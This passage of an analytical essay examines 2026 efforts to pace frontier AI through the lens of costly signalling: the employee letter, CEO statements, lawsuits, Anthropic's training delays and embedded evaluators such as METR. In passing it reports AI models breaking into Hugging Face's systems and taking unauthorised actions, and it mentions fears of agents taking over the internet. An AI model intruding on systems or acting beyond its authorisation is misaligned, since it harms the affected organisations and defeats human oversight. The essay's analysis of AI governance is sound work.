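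Hassabis's answer still revealed something about his views, because a chief executive who was confident of winning and saw little danger would have had no reason to accept the idea, and could have said that a pause would delay cures for diseases. He gave the answer on a stage in front of reporters, so the other companies' leaders could assume that all of them had heard it. Any of them could have replied that their company would do the same.

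By July, according to Semafor, Hassabis had a more specific proposal. The United States would set up a standards body, companies would share new models with it 30 days before launch, and the leading developers would coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks. This is similar to the scheme in *Coordinated Pausing*. An outside body would announce when the condition had been met, so the companies wouldn't have to watch one another for the first sign of a slowdown.

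### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society might therefore need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody has the tools to slow the whole frontier at once. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on such tools, so that the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

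The letter was closer to Samin's suggestion than to Trazzi's. Its signatories asked for a way to check that everyone is complying, which a conditional pledge needs in order to work, but they did not promise to stop under any condition. In Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, experts explain that the companies want a neutral, government-backed arrangement that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

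The letter had 1,134 signatures when Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported it on the first day. The count on the website later reached 1,171, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, gives 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included some of the most senior people at rival companies:

- **Anthropic:** chief executive Dario Amodei and several other co-founders
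- **OpenAI:** chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen
- **Google DeepMind:** chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon
- **Meta:** AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao
- **Thinking Machines:** chief scientist John Schulman

Neither Altman nor Hassabis was among the prominent signatories shown on the website.

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the first day's list, which shows 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and 18 from elsewhere. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, cites an estimate based on LinkedIn's staff numbers that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's. Mowshowitz noted that Musk's xAI, by then part of SpaceX, was conspicuously absent.

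### What became common knowledge

Schulman wrote beside his signature that the letter "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". It could make it common knowledge that senior people at several rival companies think they might need a mechanism for slowing down together. A research chief who had privately thought so and signed could now see that her counterparts thought so too, and she knew that they could see her name.

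Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, hoped for more, writing that coordination becomes possible once people in China, the United States and at the various companies all see that the others also think "we need to slow this down". But the letter doesn't say anyone needs to slow down, and almost all of the first signatories worked for four American companies.

The two comments address different parts of the coordination problem. Public agreement that a slowdown might be needed helps establish that the companies are in a stag hunt, but not that any of them will slow down. Schulman seems to have seen this, because he added that he would like the companies to start designing mechanisms themselves before the government got involved.

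The letter may have been more informative inside the companies. A worried researcher at Anthropic could now see that more than 500 colleagues had signed, though she couldn't tell how many of them would do anything more. The signers included Jacob Coxon and David Robinson, who resigned that autumn, and Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic, who wrote that he did not think the pace of AI was dangerous yet.

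ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN wire story, reported that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI down. Many members of the public may therefore remember a stronger demand than the employees made, and assume that everyone else does too.

### What signing cost

Most employees risked very little by signing. Their companies' chief scientists had signed, and so had Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). An ambitious employee with no fear of AI could have signed to please her manager. Employees of Google and Meta may have taken a slightly greater risk, since the press reported company endorsements only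 from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Of the first 1,134 signatories of the July 2026 letter, 267, nearly a quarter, hid their names. They may have worried about future employers or online harassment, or valued their privacy. Two years earlier, all four people who signed the *Right to Warn* letter while working at OpenAI did so anonymously. By July 2026, hundreds of their colleagues publicly asked for a way to slow AI down, which is good evidence that speaking had become safer.

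The companies gave up little by endorsing the letter. OpenAI wrote only that AI might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, which left the company free to continue at full speed. In the same period it signed another open letter, organised by Microsoft, against restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison notes that Anthropic did not sign the second letter. A company can support both causes without contradicting itself, but open-weight models could make it harder to slow frontier AI development, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. OpenAI did not have to say what it would do if the two causes conflicted.

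### What the letter left open

The signatories did not define "pace" or say what evidence would justify slowing down, who would decide, how much development should slow, or what would happen to a company that refused. Lauren Deason, an engineer at Meta, signed but wrote that "much more clarity" was needed about what "pace" meant. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not be excessive. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted companies to put more of their effort into safety, and did not take slowing down to mean less research and development.

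The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that signatories also disagreed about whether a slowdown was desirable. Danny Sawyer of Google thought pacing AI would be extremely difficult and could do more harm than good, but that careful plans would be better than a panicked reaction to a crisis. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

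Mowshowitz thought the vagueness was deliberate and defended it. The organisers could win support from people who disagreed about the danger by asking for the ability to slow down rather than for a slowdown. Nate Soares called the letter "decent by the standards of 2024" and complained that its first sentence, which says a dramatically better future is "not guaranteed", was a strange way to describe a technology that might destroy civilisation. He thought the signatories should have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research accelerates out of control. Mowshowitz also preferred that sentence, but thought the word "stop" would have driven many signatories away.

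### "You could just stop"

The most common criticism, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026), was that the signatories were asking the government to prevent work that they could stop doing themselves. A company in a stag hunt has a good reason not to stop alone, but that doesn't explain why Amodei and the other leaders who signed didn't offer to stop if named rivals did. A sincere company would have lost almost nothing by making that offer. The newsletter similarly argues that people this senior could have proposed a date, draft criteria or a coalition.

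Antitrust law is one possible explanation. Stephanie Chan, a research scientist at Google, named it in her comment as an obstacle to coordination. A government could remove that obstacle by approving or imposing an agreement. Another possible explanation is that the companies had no reliable way to check on each other, so a conditional pledge would have meant little. The letter's request for technical tools fits this explanation. But a company that only wanted credit for caution would also have preferred a letter with no promise in it.

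Other critics saw regulatory capture. The policy analyst Adam Thierer objected to two leading companies asking for limits on their whole industry, and argued that a global body would not restrain China. Several signatories also worried about China, but concluded that an agreement had to include it. Dean Ball of OpenAI thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with.

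One reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that the letter would influence anyone. He argued that employees' letters work when they put pressure on management. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board brought back Altman, who was chief executive again within days. That letter was a conditional pledge with a clear demand, and its signatories could do serious damage by leaving. The signatories of July 2026 made no threat, and the government they addressed did not depend on them. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful, because officials know that they can't judge the technology themselves and a credible public signal makes it politically safer for them to act.

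## The chief executives' call for a slower pace, September 2026

The employees who wrote in July 2026 asked for the means to slow AI down, but did not say that anyone should use them yet. On Saturday 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned, the head of Anthropic said it was time to slow down, and three of his rivals agreed the same day. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the order of events in Eastern time.

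| Time | Who | What he wrote | What he committed his company to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Dario Amodei, Anthropic | An essay of about 3,800 words | Giving outside evaluators access like that of employees |
| 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing |
| 12:30 p.m. | Sam Altman, OpenAI | "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" | The same access for evaluators |
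| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay "points towards the right path forward" | Nothing |

Musk's reply surprised people most, because he had stayed out of the industry's recent calls for a slowdown. Hassabis chairs Google DeepMind and is chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, so he probably could not decide alone how fast Google builds AI. Berkowitz's timeline includes nobody from Meta.

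### Two reasons and three steps

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Second, he feared that this process, known as recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results.

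Amodei's other reason was the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. It did little damage, but he argued that more capable AI agents with the same faults could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that such agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. Anthropic and other companies had had milder incidents, and he asked every frontier company to act as if OpenAI's had been its own.

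The incident gave the chief executives a public event to point to. Each could assume that the others had read about it, and none could easily dismiss it as a rival's carelessness. But they could still draw different lessons from it. David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump, suggested in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that the fears were overblown and "becoming a panic".

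Amodei also said he had thought a pause pointless in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn how to control advanced AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers could learn much more from current models, and he thought an extra year or two of research before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

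His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company lets outside assessors, such as the non-profit METR, work inside it. They check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies.
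2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

According to ABC News, he thought the most feasible international agreement would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. He expected joint testing of models before release to be harder, and a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compared the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other.

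### Why public replies did more than private calls

If the four men had spoken only by telephone, they would have needed six calls for every pair to talk, and Musk would still not have known what Altman had told Hassabis. Any of them could also have told a rival that he favoured a slower pace while telling his own staff the opposite.

They all posted to the same audience. Each reply mentioned Amodei or his essay, and anyone replying could see the earlier replies. By the evening, each of the four could be nearly certain that the other three, their employees, and most journalists and officials who follow AI had seen the whole exchange. Nobody had to confirm that a message had arrived, so the doubts that keep players from coordinating in the electronic mail game never arose.

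How much observers can learn about a leader's sincerity from his reply depends on when he gives it. Suppose 90 percent of sincere leaders would endorse such an essay at any time. An insincere leader might do so only 25 percent of the time if no rival had spoken, but 75 percent of the time once three had, because his silence would then be conspicuous. An observer who was initially 50 percent confident that a leader was sincere should become about 78 percent confident if he speaks first, but only about 55 percent confident if he speaks fourth. Hassabis had said in January that he would support a pause if everyone else paused too, so observers had other evidence about him.

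Endorsing the essay became riskier two days later. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that on 14 September Trump called the essay's premise a "sick conspiracy" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Defending the essay after that risked offending him, so it would have been better evidence of sincerity than the original posts. Grech, who thought Musk had given up nothing by posting his three words, wrote on 17 September that neither Musk nor Altman had yet defended the position. Three days of silence is weak evidence that they were insincere, since both may have preferred to lobby the president in private. Later that month Trump had all their companies sign the White House Accord, but it did not require any of them to slow down.

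### How slow, and who would check

Amodei wrote that pacing would not halt training or technical progress, and that progress would "still seem fast". He wrote that companies should take "adequate time" to make their models safe, and that outsiders should confirm this. None of the four leaders specified a rate, a date or a capability that his company would hold back from building.

That vagueness could cause trouble even among sincere companies. Suppose one company takes "slow" to mean half speed and another, 10 percent slower. After a year, the first has made six months' worth of progress and the second almost eleven. The first will think the second cheated, even though the second believes it kept its word.

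Embedded evaluators could find out how fast a company was really moving, which outsiders can't easily do. But in Amodei's plan their job is to check whether a company keeps its commitments, and no company had made a commitment about speed. There was also no penalty, which Amodei left to governments. In November, he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still opposed stopping development altogether, calling it infeasible and undesirable.

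Competition with China limits how far American companies can slow down on their own. Amodei accepted this in September, writing that projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead. Berkowitz saw no sign that anyone in China was having similar second thoughts, though the head of the Chinese developer Z.ai had signed the superintelligence statement a year earlier.

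The limit may be tight. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and cut their speed by half while Chinese companies carry on. After 16 months the lead is gone, and the Americans have delayed their own progress by only eight months. Amodei wanted an extra year or two. To get that without falling behind, American companies would need a lead of at least a year, or Chinese companies would have to slow down too. This may be why he combined talks with China with continued controls on exports to it. He also argued that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up relatively little strategic advantage.

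### Sacks's dare

Late that Saturday night, Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know that they were after regulatory capture or trying to influence the November elections. He told them the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He accused the companies of wanting to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel" and to replace product liability, the law that makes companies pay for harm their products cause, with a government approval process.

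Sacks was demanding a costly signal, but a sincere company might also refuse to send it. In the two-company game, slowing alone is the worst outcome for a company whether it has stag hunt or prisoner's dilemma payoffs. If neither kind of company would slow alone, observers can't tell which kind a company is from its failure to do so.

Anthropic had already given this sort of answer, saying that a pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" but would not start the wider public deliberation that was missing (quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). This reply has the same limit as the argument about China, because a company that is ahead can slow down by up to the length of its lead without losing first place. If Anthropic was two months ahead of OpenAI, it could have offered to give up one of those months.

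Sacks's answer to the problem of slowing alone was to tell two companies to agree with each other. But Google and SpaceXAI were also at or near the frontier, and an agreement to hold back products might break the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust law. By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Act, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI down. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

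The openness that created common knowledge therefore also gave the plaintiffs their evidence. They may still struggle to prove an agreement, since nobody had said how much to slow down or promised to slow down if the others did. But a lawyer advising a chief executive that month would have had good reason to warn against making a precise conditional offer, which was what rivals most needed to hear.

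Legal risk does not excuse companies from doing what the law already allows. Altman said that OpenAI could work on safety without new legislation or an antitrust exemption, and a company can delay its own model without anyone's permission. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks in the meantime. An exemption could help sincere companies, but it could also be dangerous, because companies allowed to discuss how quickly to release models might also discuss prices. A narrow exemption, with officials present at the talks, would reduce that danger.

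Sacks preferred to let product liability and the market discipline AI companies. Constantin reports that from 9 December 2026 the European Union treats standalone software as a product under strict liability, so an injured person does not have to prove negligence. In his November essay, Amodei replied to people who think liability is enough. He wanted regulation as well, and said that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees, because liability alone gives companies too little reason to avoid the largest disasters. A company worth $1 trillion that causes $10 trillion of damage can pay for at most a tenth of it, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue.

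### Whether Amodei should set the pace

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he says but complains that Amodei's concern "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". He argues that Anthropic was winning the race, that all of Amodei's proposals would benefit it, and that it could revise them whenever they got in its way. He adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public, whereas Altman had just postponed OpenAI's share offering.

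Karpf was particularly critical of the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors have influence because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees at the next desk, he argued, they would eventually apply for jobs there. If they earned as much, the money would come from people deeply invested in Anthropic. He thought the evaluators would be less like bank supervisors than like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before that company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

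Karpf's description of the plan as self-regulation is not quite fair, since Amodei asked governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory for other frontier companies and wanted government support for coordination. The description is more accurate for the period before any such law, because a company that can dismiss its evaluators at any time has made only a weak commitment. People would probably notice if it dismissed them, though, and might suspect that it had something to hide.

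Karpf's point about Anthropic's interests also limits what a rival can learn from the essay. If rules modelled on Anthropic's existing practices would burden its competitors more than Anthropic, calling for those rules is not a sacrifice. It isn't evidence of insincerity either, because a company that took safety seriously would also have adopted such practices early and wanted others to follow. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, reaches a practical conclusion similar to Karpf's. Noah thinks Trump is wrong that AI needs no regulation, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

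### Words that become expensive later

The antitrust suit attached legal risk to statements that had carried little risk when the leaders posted them. On 12 November, non-profits including Public Citizen filed a second suit in San Francisco against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division, asking the court to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity. The antitrust plaintiffs, by contrast, quoted the executives to argue that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down.

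Later harm to the speaker makes a warning more credible only if the speaker expected it and it would hurt an insincere speaker more than a sincere one. Legal fees do not meet the second condition, because they are the same for both. The court order that the non-profits want comes closer. If it bound every developer, it would hurt a company that expects to win the race and help one that would prefer a joint slowdown. An executive who wanted to win would therefore have had more reason to avoid statements that could help to produce such an order. This is only weak evidence that the executives were sincere, because they may have thought such an order very unlikely. The order would also leave Chinese developers free to continue, so even a sincere company might oppose it in court.

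The suits could also make executives say less. If plaintiffs can quote every public warning, companies will have their lawyers check each one, and rivals will learn less about each other's views. Silence offers only limited protection, though, since the non-profits also sued Meta, whose leaders had not signed the 2023 extinction statement.

Anthropic's leaked share prospectus also warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such a warning could be costly for a company about to sell shares to the public, since a fall of just 1 percent in a $2 trillion valuation would be $20 billion. But Amodei had been describing these risks in public for years, so investors had probably already taken them into account. Karpf notes that the company was also boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion.

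The warning also helps protect Anthropic from lawsuits. American securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose the risks that would matter to investors, and shareholders who lost money after an AI disaster could sue if Anthropic had left that risk out. A company that did not fear AI might include the same sentence on its lawyers' advice, so the prospectus is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

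The disclosure may be more useful for holding the executives to what they have said. An executive can dismiss a post on X as a passing remark more easily than a risk that the company's lawyers have put in writing for investors. The disclosure protects Anthropic from its shareholders, but it could also help people outside the company who sue it for building something it had called a danger to humanity.

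## Delayed releases, outside evaluators and other costs companies have borne

When David Sacks dared the AI companies in September 2026 to slow down on their own, Anthropic could have answered that it had already made sacrifices. Amodei wrote in November that at many points it had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead", though this is the company's own account. A sacrifice shows rivals that a company is sincere only if they can tell it happened and an indifferent company would not have made it.

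### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. It used the model for safety research and began offering it to customers in March 2023, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed. In its 2023 report on signalling, CSET treated the delay as a costly signal, because Anthropic had let a rival reach the market first instead of starting a rush. The report was more critical of OpenAI, whose launch of ChatGPT had made other companies hurry.

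Helen Toner, one of the paper's three authors, sat on OpenAI's board. According to The New York Times, Altman complained to her and told colleagues that the paper could harm OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended the paper as academic work. The board dismissed Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. When he returned, Toner left the board. She later said that after the paper appeared, he had misled other directors in an attempt to remove her.

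Toner's praise was more credible than the same praise from Anthropic, because it didn't benefit her own company. But her sincerity doesn't show how much the delay cost Anthropic. The strength of a costly signal depends on what the sender expected to lose. The cost looks enormous after ChatGPT's success, but in mid-2022 hardly anyone expected a chatbot to become so popular. Anthropic was also a young company without a consumer product, and might have launched late for ordinary reasons. It explained the decision only after the rush it had hoped to avoid had begun.

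### Mythos Preview and the summer pause

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit software flaws. The company limited access to selected organisations that could use it to find and repair such flaws, and did not put it on general sale.

Outsiders could easily confirm this restriction by trying to buy access, but the reason for it was harder to check. A company that cared nothing for the public would still worry about lawsuits if a customer used its model to steal from a bank. It might also lack the chips to serve everyone, or hope that exclusivity would advertise the model's power. Anthropic continued to develop AI, so the restricted release is better evidence that it feared misuse by hackers than that it wanted to slow AI development.

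Anthropic paused some of its training that summer after its models took unauthorised actions. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, gave pretraining researchers similar tasks and stopped developing new product features. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its usual work. This was expensive, but any company whose models had just misbehaved would want to repair its systems.

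Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded an AI standards non-profit, told Fortune (2026) that such changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not "ad hoc decisions to slow down". A rival that hears of a pause only afterwards cannot plan around it. If an accident prompted the pause, the rival learns little about what the company will do when nothing has gone wrong.

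### What Anthropic announced on 30 November

In his November essay, Amodei described four further restrictions. The last column of the table gives a reason a company indifferent to safety might do the same.

| Action | What Anthropic reported | What it could cost | A self-interested reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | It moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks | Part of its lead | Protecting the model from theft |
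| Release pause | It held back general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better | Sales | Avoiding lawsuits and scandal |
| Limits on internal use | It restricted employees' use of one frontier model while it tested the model and improved monitoring | Slower research | Protecting its own systems |
| Two-week wait | It will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones | A little research progress | Earning goodwill cheaply |

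Some reports confused the pause in pretraining with the pause in releases. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treated the six weeks as a delay to the model's release, but the passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) is about pretraining. The release pause had no fixed length.

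Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Anthropic was three months ahead of its nearest American rival, the delay would use up almost half that lead, and 12 to 23 percent of a 6 to 12 month lead over Chinese companies.

The true cost may be smaller. Pretraining is only one stage of development, so a company can use the time and chips to improve its existing models. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and was moving to the next stage as it normally would. Another believed that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn, in which case Anthropic lost little ground to its closest rival.

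Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, reports that Anthropic was also using the time to move more than 100 employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. The company had repaired more than 18,000 security flaws, by its own count, and had built tightly restricted computing clusters to guard its models against theft. A hundred people working for six weeks amounts to about 11.5 years of work. Even if each employee costs $1 million a year, that is only about $12 million, so Anthropic's main loss is its lead.

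Amodei gave two main purposes for the delay, which differ as evidence of caution. One was to protect the model's weights. Even a company indifferent to safety would want that, because anyone who stole the weights would get a very expensive product for free. The other was to improve the model's alignment. A company that cared only about winning would have less reason to wait for that, unless it thought a badly aligned model would embarrass it or drive away customers. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei also wrote that no safety incident had prompted the delay. If that is true, the delay is better evidence of caution than the summer pause.

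The two-week wait is a much smaller sacrifice. If a new model makes research 10 percent faster than its predecessor, going without it for 14 days loses the company 1.4 days of progress. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require would lose it 6 to 9 days. A sincere company acting alone could still prefer the shorter wait, since its rivals would not have to wait, as they would under a law. But an indifferent company could also accept losing 1.4 days, so the trial is weak evidence of Anthropic's motives. It may be more useful as practice for a longer wait.

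### Timing, and the share sales

Anthropic's shares had begun trading publicly less than two weeks before the essay, so announcing the delay could no longer reduce what the company raised from the sale. Another of StanislavKrym's readers noticed that the six weeks would end at about the time the new Congress took its seats, and feared a "fake out". The timing would have suited a company that wanted to look careful in order to influence legislation, but a sincere company would also have wanted to speak before the legislators began work.

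OpenAI postponed its share offering that autumn, which the critic Dave Karpf compared favourably with Anthropic's decision to proceed. Selling shares pays for chips and staff, so a company that postpones a sale may have to grow more slowly, though it can usually raise money privately. OpenAI also had other reasons to wait. Its models had caused a series of embarrassing incidents, and investors might have paid less for the shares while those were in the news. Waiting also put off the disclosures that a public sale requires. The postponement would distinguish a sincere OpenAI from an insincere one only if it left the company short of money for training and OpenAI accepted that for the sake of safety, and the postponement alone doesn't establish either.

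Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes makes near-term sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decision in ways outsiders can't easily see. The last possibility is the hardest to rule out when judging a delayed release, because companies rarely announce that they had no choice.

Mowshowitz is also sceptical of what Amodei calls the "race to the top". When new recruits have chosen Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that candidates will name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which would mislead its rivals. He also considers Anthropic's own standard of safety woefully inadequate. Amodei's method may also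 spread a practice while making it weaker evidence of sincerity, because even a company indifferent to safety benefits from adopting a practice that attracts talented staff.

### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic promised embedded evaluators in September and began to carry out the promise within a week. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that a specialist AI business within Accenture, a large consulting firm, would test Anthropic's models and safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. This is the largest sum Anthropic has attached to any of these measures, but it is still an expectation rather than money spent. Accenture also makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI developers.

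METR has fewer such ties. Six of its employees started work at Anthropic in October. They have company equipment, workspace and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. It says evaluators need expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they assess.

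METR decides what to publish, and Anthropic has given up any right to veto it. But Anthropic can require METR to remove certain kinds of information, and Anthropic decides what falls into those categories. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the removed information.

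Letting in outside evaluators separates careful companies from careless ones better than most delays do, because a company with more to hide has more to lose from it. The right to remove information narrows that difference, because a careless company could use it to hide the worst evidence.

METR published its first results from this access on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that it could help other developers move faster. Much of the evidence was also open to several interpretations, so readers who had seen all of it might still have disagreed.

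METR did contradict Anthropic on one point. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would have had little reason to publish this, so it is better evidence of METR's independence than the terms of the agreement. However, one mild disagreement does not show how METR would handle a finding that threatened a launch.

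### From a claim to a signal

A delay that nobody can check may be no more credible than a promise. Suppose 60 percent of sincere companies and 5 percent of insincere ones would delay a training run, as in the example of the expensive step. An observer who could confirm the delay would go from 50 percent to 92 percent sure that the company was sincere. Now suppose another 45 percent of insincere companies would announce a delay without making one. If nobody can check, the announcement comes from 60 percent of sincere companies and 50 percent of insincere ones, and the observer becomes only 55 percent sure.

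If an evaluator exposes four in five false announcements, only 9 percent of insincere companies announce a false delay and escape detection, while another 5 percent really delay. An announcement that passes the check raises the observer's confidence to 81 percent. Confidence would rise further if companies expected exposure, because fewer would lie.

The same check can make a private act public. If only Anthropic's staff know that a training run has not started, its rivals have to take Amodei's word for it. If METR published a confirmation, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI could all read it, and each would know that the others could too. METR's November reports came out before Amodei announced the delay, so they could not confirm it. But people working inside the company with such broad access could probably tell whether a run that large had begun.

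Two other checks are weaker. One of StanislavKrym's readers argued that if a pause were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would expose it. An employee might, but Coxon's case shows how much a person can lose by speaking out. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, shareholders can also sue it for false statements that affect the value of their shares. That makes an outright lie financially risky, but Anthropic could describe an ordinary gap between training runs as a safety delay without saying anything a court would call false.

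Rivals also need results they can compare. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, said in October that inconsistent methods make comparison difficult, and that a weaker model with better surrounding software can outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who confirmed that two companies had both "slowed down" would reassure neither if the companies had measured progress differently.

### A limit that rivals could measure

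OpenAI proposed such a measure on 22 November. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing between four equally likely words. If the probability is one in two, the perplexity is 2. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and lower values of both are better.

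Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures over time, admitting that they gave competitors a clearer picture of its position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for doing this "at a real cost to itself". The disclosure is a useful signal because a company that wants to win has more to lose by informing its rivals than one that wants to agree on a joint limit. But the figures also showed OpenAI's pretraining improving very quickly, which could impress investors and recruits.

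On 30 November, the same day as Amodei's essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made the idea part of a larger plan. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, writes that developers would have to show that their safeguards worked before each step up in capability. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, adds that the limits could loosen as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

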